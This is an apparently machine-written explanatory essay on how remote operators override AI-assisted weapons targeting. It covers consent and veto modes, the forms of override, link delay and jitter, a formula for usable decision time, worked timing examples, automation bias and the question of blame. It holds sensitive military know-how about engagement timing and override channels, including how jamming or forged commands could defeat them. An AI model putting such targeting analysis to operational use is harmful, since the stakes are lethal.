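# Override functions and the display of communication delay in AI-assisted targeting by remote operators

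## How a person supervises automated targeting from a distance

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to detect, identify, track, rank or propose targets for a weapon, regardless of who decides to fire. A remote operator often supervises or controls the weapon system from a control station, which may be in the next valley or on another continent. The operator watches the scene on a screen and responds with a joystick, keyboard or button. Armed drones are the best-known example.

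An override is any action by the operator that stops, changes or reverses what the automation is doing or about to do. It depends on a two-way communication link, which delays both the picture the operator sees and the commands that reach the weapon. Few people would notice a delay of a tenth of a second, but with a delay of several seconds, an operator can press a stop button while the screen still shows the missile on its rail, even though it has already launched. Designers therefore have to decide how to show the delay on the screen and how to build a control that works despite it.

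Software now does much more of the work than it did twenty years ago. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) described the Predator, an early American armed drone, as largely manual, with a crew that aimed both the camera and the targeting laser by hand. Automatic target detection, recognition and tracking were then mostly research programmes. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I*, a 2026 legal analysis of American combat drones, describes Lattice, an operating system from the company Anduril that merges data from many sensors, classifies threats and helps set mission priorities for a whole team of unmanned vehicles under one human operator. The institute's companion piece, *Compliance by Design II*, describes a four-hour flight test in February 2026 in which a person on the ground gave a drone high-level commands and software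 from Collins Aerospace worked out how the drone should fly to follow them.

### The steps of one engagement

Air forces divide an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial digest of US doctrine, notes that the sequence is colloquially called the "kill chain". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the list grew out of an October 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force Chief of Staff, that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later. For a remote operator, it is more useful to divide the attack into eight steps, because the chances to intervene differ from one step to the next.

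Suppose an armed drone is circling above a road, its operator is thousands of kilometres away, and the crew has set the software to look for trucks carrying rocket launchers.

The software first *detects* vehicles by searching the video and drawing a box around each one it finds, which the operator can see. This step is automated because there can be more imagery than people can review. The National Research Council reported that the aircraft carrier USS Truman, while preparing for the 2003 Iraq war, received imagery at four megabits per second and switched the feed off after four days because its analysts could not keep up. If the software misses a vehicle, no box appears, and an operator who watches the boxes may miss the vehicle too.

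To *identify* the vehicle, the software compares it with a set of known classes and attaches a label, perhaps with a confidence figure. The operator can zoom in, switch to the infrared camera or ask an analyst. Identification happens early in the process. In NATO's allied targeting doctrine (2016), a reservation by Italy places positive identification in the "fix" step, before tracking and targeting. All later steps rely on this identification, which gets older as they proceed.

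The software then *tracks* the truck, moving the box with it from frame to frame and estimating the truck's position when a building hides it. The operator has to check that the box is still on the same truck when it reappears. The next decision is which target to *select*. The software ranks the candidates and proposes one, possibly with a weapon and a direction of attack, and the operator sees the proposal as a highlighted symbol or an entry in a list.

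A person must *approve* the attack, or at least have the chance to refuse it. The operator weighs the proposal against the rules of engagement, often with a commander or a lawyer on the line. On *release*, the drone runs its own checks and fires, and the operator learns of the launch only when the picture of it arrives. The weapon's own seeker, or a laser spot that the drone holds on the target, then *guides* the weapon. If a person steers that spot through a satellite, every correction arrives late. Dougherty, Hill and Moore simulated this problem in 2002 in *Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena*. Last, software can *assess* the result by comparing images from before and after the strike, while the operator judges what the weapon hit and whether to fire again.

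### Consent mode and veto mode

In consent mode, an automated targeting system engages only after an operator approves the target. In veto mode, it engages unless an operator stops it in time, so it will go ahead if the operator doesn't respond.

In *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, Olson and Wuennenberg take the ideas of management by consent and management by exception from the aviation researcher Billings, and apply both to a drone whose software detects another aircraft on a collision course. Under management by consent, the drone needs the operator's permission before it turns away, and the operator needs enough information and time to judge whether the turn is a good one. Research they cite suggests that this is hard to achieve under time pressure. Under management by exception, the drone turns at once and the operator may intervene afterwards.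 The operator no longer has to approve the turn, but the task may be more demanding in another way, because he or she must recognise what the aircraft is doing, work out why, and have some means of changing it.

The example applies only partly to weapons, because a drone that has turned away needlessly can turn back, but an explosion can't be undone. A veto in targeting is therefore useful only before a fixed moment. The veto window is the time between the system's selection of a target and the last moment at which the engagement can be stopped, measured at the weapon rather than on the operator's screen.

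Patriot, an American air defence missile system, has both a consent mode (semi-automatic) and a veto mode (automatic). The psychologist John Hawley, a former air defence officer writing for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes the semi-automatic mode as more computerised than earlier systems but still with the operator in the loop. In automatic mode, the system can complete an engagement by itself unless the crew stops it. Legal writers often call this having a "human on the loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a definition of human-on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them. US policy has its own official categories.

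A single aircraft may use different modes for different tasks. Olson and Wuennenberg give the example of a drone that reports its position automatically but leaves collision avoidance to a human. A targeting system could likewise track targets without approval but wait for the operator's consent before firing. An operator who knows only that "the system is in automatic mode" then can't tell what it will do if they don't respond.

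### The forms of override

An operator can intervene at several points, and the means change as the engagement proceeds. In order of time, the operator can:

- reject a proposed target, before anybody has approved anything;
- withdraw an approval that the system has not yet acted on;
- order the system to hold fire, which blocks every release and not just one;
- divert a weapon in flight to empty ground, or make it abort, provided that the weapon can receive commands after launch;
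- switch off a function, for instance automatic selection, and go back to doing that part by hand;
- recall the platform, so that the drone leaves the area with whatever weapons it has left.

Operators can switch off a function or recall the platform at any time, but they tend to need these overrides once something has gone wrong. Rejecting a proposal in consent mode is the easiest override to use despite a delay, because the system doesn't act on the proposal while the rejection is in transit. Diverting a missile is the hardest, because the command must cross the link during a flight that may last only seconds.

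An operator often cannot override an automated aircraft by taking the controls. Olson and Wuennenberg point out that Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, gives its operator only a limited ability to fly it manually, so the operator intervenes by changing the instructions and waiting for the aircraft to follow them. They add that airline pilots often find such reprogramming difficult. Hobbs's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a NASA-affiliated overview, quotes a drone pilot who put his aircraft into a holding pattern and watched it turn the wrong way. Because a holding pattern leaves time for a second try, he could override the aircraft and order the pattern again, but it made the same wrong turn before he managed to redirect it.

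The most drastic form of override in civil aviation is flight termination, in which the pilot deliberately crashes or ditches the aircraft to protect people on the ground. Hobbs and Shively, in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, observed that nobody had yet established what information a pilot needs to make that decision. They also warned that someone may trigger it by accident, a risk that applies to any powerful stop control.

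### Where the delay comes from

Picture age is the time between an event at the scene and its appearance on the operator's screen. The camera captures a frame, and software compresses the video because raw video would overwhelm the link. The radio transmits it, often through a satellite and then ground networks, and the control station decodes and displays it. Each step adds to the picture age. If target-recognition software sits somewhere along the path, its processing time adds to the age of the boxes and labels as well.

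The operator's command travels back to the weapon system in similar steps. The control station registers the press of a button and packages the command, the uplink carries it, and the onboard computer checks it and passes it to the right component. Command delay is the time from the operator's action until the weapon system receives the command, and doesn't include the time the machine then takes to respond. Picture age and command delay add up to the round-trip delay. A remote operator experiences both, while a hobbyist flying a model aircraft in a park, as Hobbs remarks, experiences only the command delay because he looks at the aircraft directly.

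Hobbs puts the uplink delay from a nearby ground antenna at around 100 milliseconds, most of it from signal processing at the two ends rather than distance. Distance matters more when the signal passes through a satellite in geostationary orbit. These satellites sit almost 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come down again, and better electronics cannot shorten that.

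The best recent delay measurements come from a civil test. For *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in Challenging Terrain* (2024), a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, uAvionix put drone radios into a small Cessna and recorded 15 flights over a lake in Montana on a single day in October 2024. The company makes such equipment, so its praise of the results calls for some caution, though the raw delays call for less. For military links, the open literature offers ranges. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* takes its ranges from a Dutch defence report of 2005. Two papers by NASA researchers give further figures. *The Use of a Satellite Communications Systems for Command and Control*, by Howell, Jones and colleagues, repeats second-hand values for commercial satellite networks, including one for Iridium taken from Wikipedia. Hayashi, Keeler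 and colleagues (2022) estimate the delay for voice sent over a drone's control link.

| Link | Delay | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground radio, C-band | 0.025 s one way | measured average | uAvionix |
| Ground radio, nearby antenna | about 0.1 s one way | typical value | Hobbs |
| Starlink, low-orbit satellites | under 0.1 s one way when stable | measured average | uAvionix |
| Mobile phone network (LTE) | about 1 s one way, spikes above 15 s | measured | uAvionix |
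| Older L-band satellite links | over 1 s on average, often 5–10 s | earlier tests by the same company | uAvionix |
| Iridium, low-orbit satellites | 1.8 s or more, round trip | quoted average | Howell and colleagues |
| Military link beyond line of sight | 0.25–1.0 s one way | quoted range | Thirtyacre |
| Voice by ground link, satellite, long satellite path | 0.4 s, 0.9 s, 2.0 s one way | estimates | Hayashi and colleagues |

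None of these figures was measured on a weapon system's own link. The Montana figures cover only flight data sent from the aircraft to the ground. A camera, video compression and a screen would add delay, so the picture an operator sees over the same radios would be older. A reasonable working assumption is a round trip of about 0.2 seconds for a direct radio link and 0.5 to 2 seconds for a conventional satellite link, which is sometimes much slower. Direct radio has a short range. The NASA aircraft that Howell and colleagues describe had reliable VHF radio contact only to 35 or 40 nautical miles, and needed a satellite beyond that. Satellite links are no longer always slow, because the new low-orbit networks have shorter delays.

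### Steady delay, jitter and lost links

People can learn to allow for a steady delay to some extent. Jitter, the variation in delay from one moment to the next, is harder to deal with because the correct allowance keeps changing. Hobbs notes that even delays below 100 milliseconds can impair manual tracking, and that variable delays add to the difficulty. This is one reason nearly all remotely piloted aircraft have some automation, which the pilot supervises.

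Jitter has several causes. On Iridium, a message hops between satellites, and its delay depends on the route. During one of the Montana flights, the software that chose among the three radios switched to the mobile phone network, although the satellite link appeared to be faster then, and the delay rose. The software chose by signal quality and did not take delay into account, so the switch was not a failure.

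Sometimes the connection drops completely. The NASA aircraft lost its satellite connection in turns with a 60-degree bank, and after the first loss it regained the connection within about ten seconds of levelling out. In a little over four hours of flying, uAvionix counted almost 40 minutes without valid data on the ground radio and four and a half minutes on Starlink. The company had deliberately kept the ground radio's coverage patchy.

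Hobbs divides a lost link into three stages. In the first, the aircraft keeps obeying the last command while a timer runs, because reacting to every brief gap would be disruptive. When the timer expires, the aircraft begins the link-loss behaviour the crew programmed in advance, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set point. In the third stage the link returns, and the pilot must make sure that inputs made during the outage do not cause a sudden manoeuvre. One pilot, tired of the aircraft turning for home at every short outage, undermined this scheme by setting the timer to just under the length of the whole mission. For an armed system in veto mode, the first stage is the most dangerous because the last command received may have been permission to proceed.

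When an operator sends a command and gets no response, they cannot at first tell a long delay from a lost link. The ground software in Montana dealt with this by showing a newly commanded flight mode in red and turning it white once the aircraft had acknowledged the command.

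## Why operators are given the power to override

Supporters give five main reasons for an override. The targeting software may pick the wrong object. The scene may change after the software picks the right one. The operator may know something that the sensors cannot detect. The system may malfunction, or an enemy may deceive it. Finally, somebody has to be accountable for the attack. A delayed link weakens some of these reasons much more than others.

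### The software picks the wrong object

Even accurate software makes mostly wrong proposals when lawful targets are rare. In a hypothetical example, a drone's software examines 1,000 objects along a road, ten of which are lawful targets (objects that the law of war allows the force to attack). The software detects 95% of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 objects, so on average it proposes 9.5 lawful targets and 19.8 other objects. Only about 32% of its proposals (9.5 of 29.3) are right.

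An operator then reviews the proposals and rejects 80% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. About 9.0 right and 4.0 wrong proposals remain, so about 70% are right. The operator lets through 95% of the right proposals but only 20% of the wrong ones, which multiplies the odds that a proposal is right by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. This raises the odds from 0.48 to 1 (9.5 to 19.8) before the review to about 2.3 to 1 after it.

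The operator in this example is no better an observer than the software. An operator who searched all 1,000 objects alone and passed 20% of the harmless ones would flag 198 harmless objects, ten times as many as the software. The operator helps by acting as a second filter. The review prevents almost 16 wrong attacks and loses only about half a lawful target.

| Invented case | Right proposals left | Wrong proposals left | Share right |
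|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Operator rejects 80% of the wrong and 5% of the right | 9.0 | 4.0 | 70% |
| Same operator, but half of all rejections arrive too late | 9.3 | 11.9 | 44% |
| Operator rejects only 20% of the wrong and 5% of the right | 9.0 | 15.8 | 36% |

The example assumes that the operator has time to examine every proposal, that rejections take effect, and that lawful targets are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 objects were lawful targets, 84% of the software's proposals would be correct before anyone reviewed them.

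Above all, it assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. An operator might reject 80% of harmless objects picked at random but fewer of the 19.8 wrong proposals, because those objects looked enough like targets to fool the software. A farm truck carrying pipes that the software mistakes for a rocket launcher may also look like one to a person watching the same blurred video, especially with a box around it labelled "launcher". The last row of the table shows an operator who shares most of the software's errors and so adds very little.

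Several sources can agree and all be wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours into the fight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

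No AI took part. If three sources are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. But if the intercepts led the snipers to expect an enemy there, the snipers' report depended partly on the intercepts.

Ramos concludes that it would be a mistake to let a machine make the decision he got wrong. He accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and he would let it inform the human but not decide. He limits his claim to close ground combat, and thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The incident alone doesn't establish his conclusion, because a human with good sources and experienced soldiers still made the wrong decision. It is better evidence for adding a second check that works differently from the first, whichever of the two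 is human.

### The scene changes, or the operator knows more

A correct identification can become wrong within seconds. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross on the standard cases, in which a fighter surrenders or is wounded and so gains protection from attack, or civilians enter the area. Attackers then have a legal duty to cancel the attack. This reason for an override would remain even if the software identified every target correctly, unless it also kept checking for such changes until the last moment.

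Delay weakens this reason for an override more than any other. If a bus turns onto the road two seconds before impact and the picture is one second old, the operator sees the bus with one second left, and the override command must arrive within that second. Shortening the time between the decision and the impact may help more here than any override button.

An operator may know the context of an engagement before it begins. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer intent from the surroundings, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. A remote operator loses some of this advantage by seeing the child from above through a camera. But the operator may have learned by telephone that refugees are due on the road that afternoon, and a two-second delay does not affect that knowledge.

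An override can prevent a mistaken attack only if the relevant knowledge reaches the person who can stop it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relying on the Los Angeles Times, describes the investigation of a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst had written a note that the target was a school, but others missed it and the military's computer systems did not exchange the information. An override would not have helped an operator who had never seen the note.

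### The system fails, or an enemy deceives it

Testers can protect a system only against the failures they have thought of. Defense One (2015) concluded from this that some failures will always occur, particularly when an enemy is trying to cause them, so weapons should fail safely. It proposed "human circuit breakers", people who halt a system that begins to fail, and "human firewalls" against hacking and false signals. The model was the stock market, where regulators introduced trading halts after the "flash crash" of 2010. The analogy is imperfect because a market halt triggers automatically, while a person has to notice the problem first.

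*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), as quoted by Gizmodo, describes the worst case, in which a weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while other weapons of the same type fail in the same way. An override doesn't prevent the first mistake, but even a slow one is worth having because it limits this kind of damage. If a faulty gun fires every ten seconds and its operator needs half a minute to notice and stop it, the gun still fires three or four shots, but the operator stops it before it empties the magazine.

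The most famous override of a false alarm came in 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided not to alert his superiors after a computerised warning system detected an apparent American missile launch. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they call for a human in the loop. But Petrov had the advantage of being able to stop the process by doing nothing, as in consent mode, rather than having to get a stop command to a weapon in time.

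An operator can also override a machine that is working correctly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically, as designed, but the operators believed too much water was flowing and shut the pumps off. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

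The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Their override worked as they intended but made the accident much worse, because the display had misled them. A targeting display that shows an old picture as if it were current can mislead an operator in the same way.

### Someone has to answer for the attack

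Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, argue that accountability has long deterred people from doing harm, and that autonomous weapons undermine it because machines can't be punished in court or feel the threat of punishment. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a hypothetical weapon that keeps learning in the field and mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. The person responsible might be the commander who authorised its use, the operator who activated it, the developer, the engineers who trained the model or the authority that certified it. An override seems to settle the question because it means one identifiable person could have stopped the attack.

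Accountability doesn't strictly require an override, however. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that AI continues a long trend, from artillery to precision weapons, of distancing those who use force from those who suffer it, but does not fundamentally change the moral structure. On that view, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon could answer for it much as he answers for an artillery barrage, which also can't be recalled once fired.

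An override adds a person who could have refused this particular attack. This is valuable only if the person had enough information and time to refuse. Ramos told his commander immediately that the shooting was his decision and responsibility. He could say so because his men fired only on his order.

### False confidence

Commanders may accept a riskier system because a human is supervising it, even if the human has stopped checking. Keating cites a *+972 Magazine* report that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members as targets and reportedly made errors as much as 10% of the time. In the invented example above, if the operator approves every proposal, 32% of the approved proposals are right.

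The number of targets makes this worse. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people presumably shared the review. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine, asks what is left of human approval when there are more targets than any operator can review.

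A recent near miss supports both sides. Citing unnamed sources, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the American military prepared to act against a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to examine the intelligence, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report, which military officials treated as regular intelligence. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises the story.

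Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce the report, and stopped the operation. By then, other people had accepted the report and passed it on. The officials caught the error after looking into how the report was produced, and they might have found nothing wrong if they had only reread its conclusions.

The objection that an override may exist only on paper is not an argument against overrides that work, but whoever relies on an override must show that it works. If an operator approves every proposal within seconds, nobody should count the operator as a safety measure. Experiments have measured how readily people accept a machine's advice, and a force can also test its own operators by planting errors in the proposals and counting how many they catch.

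### Slower defence

Some attacks leave no time to consult anyone. If a ship must wait for an operator's consent to defend itself against an approaching missile, it may sink with its crew. General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, told Breaking Defense that commanders in Afghanistan had made life-and-death decisions around a map with their staff, including a lawyer who always had a say. He warned that they would not have 30 seconds for such a discussion in a future war of long-range missiles and robot swarms.

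Armed forces accepted this argument long ago for some weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Deptula goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that well-designed autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical and that banning or overregulating them would be counterproductive. But he assumes experienced operators and suitable control measures, so his case is compatible with an override.

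The objection is strong against consent mode and much weaker against veto mode, which adds no waiting time. Commanders can also authorize automatic fire in advance, for instance at incoming missiles in one area for one hour, while the operator can still order a hold. Such an exception is easiest to defend for narrow tasks. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the American advocacy group ARI says the most urgent problem is that modern AI is spreading to a wider range of operations than the "more bounded" autonomous systems of the past.

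*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) suggests instead that teams of human operators and software "proxy operators" manage autonomous weapons together. A proxy could keep up with the weapon, but it might share the targeting software's errors, in which case the assumption of independence would fail again.

Acting quickly can also harm friendly forces. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* later fired two missiles at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group, who noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an incoming cruise missile. The people firing did not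 have that information in front of them. A voice call to stop shooting came soon after the officer's warning.

### A way in for the enemy

An override needs a receiver that accepts commands, which creates risks that a weapon without one avoids. An enemy could jam the link so that a stop command never arrives, or forge a command. It could also attack the operators and their equipment. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to an elite Russian drone unit, and that another lost most of its launch sites and antennas.

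Some forces already seem to have drawn that conclusion. Homeland Security Newswire describes a June 2026 report of ten Ukrainian drones that, according to a Ukrainian developer, found and attacked Russian soldiers on their own after losing their communications link. A Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July had an AI chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, so nobody could have called it back. These cases show only that a weapon can attack without an override channel. Neither involved an enemy using such a channel to take over a weapon.

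Encryption and authentication make forgery harder, though they don't stop jamming. A forged command to attack a new target could kill civilians, whereas a forged command to hold fire usually wastes one attack. Designers can therefore make the weapon accept only commands that stop it or send it to a safe place chosen beforehand during the last part of an engagement. But a forged hold could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, so stop commands need protection too.

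### Blame without control

Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She argues that the operator of a complex automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Her main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning then went silent because the computer rejected the extreme readings as invalid, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus had known about the icing problem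 and had begun to replace the sensors on this model, though not yet on this aircraft.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic brakes whenever it was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. She was inattentive, but Uber had asked her to watch a machine for long periods and react at the last moment, which people do badly.

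Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and her cases come from civilian life. But they apply well to a remote operator in veto mode, who may be said to have "failed to stop" an attack when the last chance to stop it had passed before the picture arrived. The harm to the operator can also be psychological. *Conscientious Centaurs*, a US military journal article on human-machine teams, warns that such teams can expose their human members to new forms of moral injury, meaning lasting distress over acts that violate their own values.

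Removing the override would spare operators the blame, but also remove the last chance to stop a wrong attack. The better reply is to match responsibility to actual control. Elish's counterexample shows that this is possible. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The public blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians, partly because investigators had found the cause before the story became widely known.

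Certification could help too, although the existing rules for autopilots show how it can go wrong. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if pilots can't do so in that time. A similar rule for remote operators would have to count only the time between the warning appearing on the operator's screen and the last moment when a command could be sent and still reach the weapon in time.

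## How delay shrinks the time available to intervene

To credit operators only with the time in which a command can still work, somebody has to calculate that time. Usable decision time, H, is what remains of the veto window after subtracting every delay that the operator cannot control:

H = W − D − U − E

Here W is the veto window, D the picture age, U the command delay, and E the machine's response time, or how long the weapon system takes to carry out a stop command after receiving it. If D, U and E together exceed W, H is negative and the operator cannot stop the engagement, however quickly they react.

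### A ten-second window

Suppose an armed drone in veto mode selects a truck and is due to fire ten seconds later. The picture age is 1.2 seconds, the command delay 0.8 seconds and the machine's response time 1 second. The operator then has 10 − 1.2 − 0.8 − 1 = 7 seconds to veto the strike.

| Time at the drone | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The software selects the truck |
| 1.2 s | The proposal appears on the operator's screen |
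| 8.2 s | Last moment at which the operator can press stop |
| 9.0 s | The command reaches the drone |
| 10.0 s | The drone completes the stop, just in time |

A countdown that starts at 10 when the message arrives overstates the operator's time by three seconds, so a corrected countdown would start at 7. An operator who presses stop after eight seconds sees two seconds left, but the stop would take effect one second after the launch. The mistake is hard to notice because the delayed picture of the launch reaches the screen exactly when the countdown hits zero.

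The terms in this formula are easy to measure wrongly. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a study of remotely controlled robots, divides the loop in much the same way, into the network link for commands, the processing of commands, the response of the robot's moving parts and the video's return. A test of the network link alone misses the other three delays. *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026) reports an average round trip of 563 milliseconds, and a minimum of 431, for a remotely controlled industrial robot. Little of that delay came from the messaging protocol; most came from the robot's controller, which checked for new instructions only at intervals.

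A weapon's computer could have the same weakness. If it checks for a stop command once a second, a command waits half a second on average and almost a full second at worst, even over a perfect link. E should include that wait. If engineers define W as ending at the last moment when a command may *arrive*, they have already allowed for E and should not subtract it again.

The seven seconds also apply only if there is one message in and one command out. An operator who wants a closer look has to tell the camera to zoom, which takes 0.8 seconds, and wait another 1.2 seconds for the new picture. Even if the camera moves instantly, that leaves five of the seven seconds, although the operator can keep thinking while waiting. Each correction to the camera's aim requires another round trip. Flaherty, writing in the trade magazine *Unmanned Systems Technology* in 2019, put the delay on satellite links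 at 600 milliseconds each way and said that the total of 1.2 seconds made it very difficult to keep a camera on a moving object.

### Reaction times and the bad tail

Operators do not all react in the same time, so H gives a probability of success rather than a yes or no. A common way to model reaction times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Most reactions then fall near the middle, but a few take much longer. Suppose the operator's median time to recognise a wrong target and press stop is 4 seconds, with a log standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of reactions take between 2.4 and 6.6 seconds. The chance of stopping the attack in time is

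P(success) = Φ(ln(H/4) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With W at 10 seconds and E at 1 second, the round-trip delay then determines the result.

| Round-trip delay (D + U) | Usable decision time (H) | Vetoes that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 8.8 s | 94% |
| 2 s | 7 s | 87% |
| 4 s | 5 s | 67% |
| 6 s | 3 s | 28% |
| 8 s | 1 s | under 1% |

The reaction times are invented, but the overall pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The first two seconds of delay cause few vetoes to fail because most operators still react in time. If jitter raises the delay from 2 to 4 seconds, the share of vetoes that fail rises from 13% to 33%, and another two seconds would make most of them fail.

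Designers who use the average delay will therefore overestimate how often the operator's veto succeeds. Suppose the round trip takes 2 seconds in nine engagements out of ten and 8 seconds in the tenth. The mean is 2.6 seconds, which would give H = 6.4 seconds and a success rate of 83%. The actual rate is 78%, because almost no veto succeeds in the slow engagements. Those engagements may also matter most, since jamming and heavy network traffic are more likely during intense fighting. The mobile phone link in the Montana flights had delay spikes longer than the window in this example.

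It is safer to calculate H from a delay that the link rarely exceeds, such as its 99th percentile. The same applies to reaction times. For this operator to succeed 99% of the time, H would have to be 12.8 seconds. With a two-second round trip, the drone would have to wait 15.8 seconds before firing.

Nuclear safety engineers already treat the problem this way. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, had a national laboratory examine ways to estimate the probability that an operator needs more time for a task than is available before something bad happens. Such a calculation covers only timing, and the operator must also recognise the error. The hypothetical operator in the previous section, who recognised 80% of the software's wrong proposals, would stop only about 70% of them with seven usable seconds and 54% with five. Both figures rest on the assumption that difficult cases take no longer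 than easy ones, which is probably optimistic.

A legal minimum can fail for the same reason. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for time-critical defences. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the five seconds run from the machine's recommendation to the engagement. The delays in the worked case would leave a remote operator only two of those seconds, so a rule meant to give this operator five would have to require eight at the weapon. Two seconds is less than the roughly three that ARI says people need to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and ARI says more time keeps helping until about seven. Those figures come from research on drivers resuming control of automated cars, so they are only a rough guide to targeting.

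ARI also cites a finding that soldiers identified targets less well when position updates were about ten seconds late, and treats this as a sign that waiting too long is harmful. But the finding shows the effect of old information, not long deliberation. A person can deliberate for ten seconds while watching an up-to-date picture. ARI confuses the two, but H and D are different quantities, and a rule should limit them separately.

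### Where the truck is when the command arrives

Delay also means the truck is no longer where the operator sees it. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it has moved 18 metres by the time its image appears on the screen. If the operator thinks for four seconds and then orders the drone to aim at the place where the truck first appeared, the command arrives six seconds after the camera recorded the truck there, by which time the truck is 90 metres away.

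An operator who keeps a crosshair on the moving video does better. The error is then 30 metres, 18 from the old picture and 12 from the late command. Dougherty and colleagues built their simulation of laser targeting around these two sources of error. They assumed that the operator always marked the displayed target perfectly and that the laser pointed exactly where commanded, so delay caused all the error. The average miss grew in proportion to both target speed and delay. Their fastest target moved at 50 feet per second, almost exactly the speed of this truck.

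They also let the target manoeuvre at random, which widened the spread of misses but did not noticeably change the average. They warned that the average might be an artefact, because random turns in opposite directions can cancel out. A driver trying to escape doesn't turn at random, so their result is weak evidence that manoeuvring is harmless.

Software can correct for steady motion by drawing the truck where its last known speed and direction would have taken it. If the truck keeps going straight at 15 metres per second, the correction removes the whole 90-metre error. But if the truck accelerates at 3 metres per second squared throughout the six-second delay, the prediction is wrong by ½ × 3 × 6² = 54 metres. A steady turn with the same sideways acceleration gives an error of about 52 metres.

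When a truck brakes, its predicted position can be less accurate than the uncorrected one. A truck that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops after five seconds and 37.5 metres. The predicted position is then 52.5 metres from the truck, while the uncorrected position is 37.5 metres from it. A truck might well brake at a checkpoint or a junction, or when someone steps into the road.

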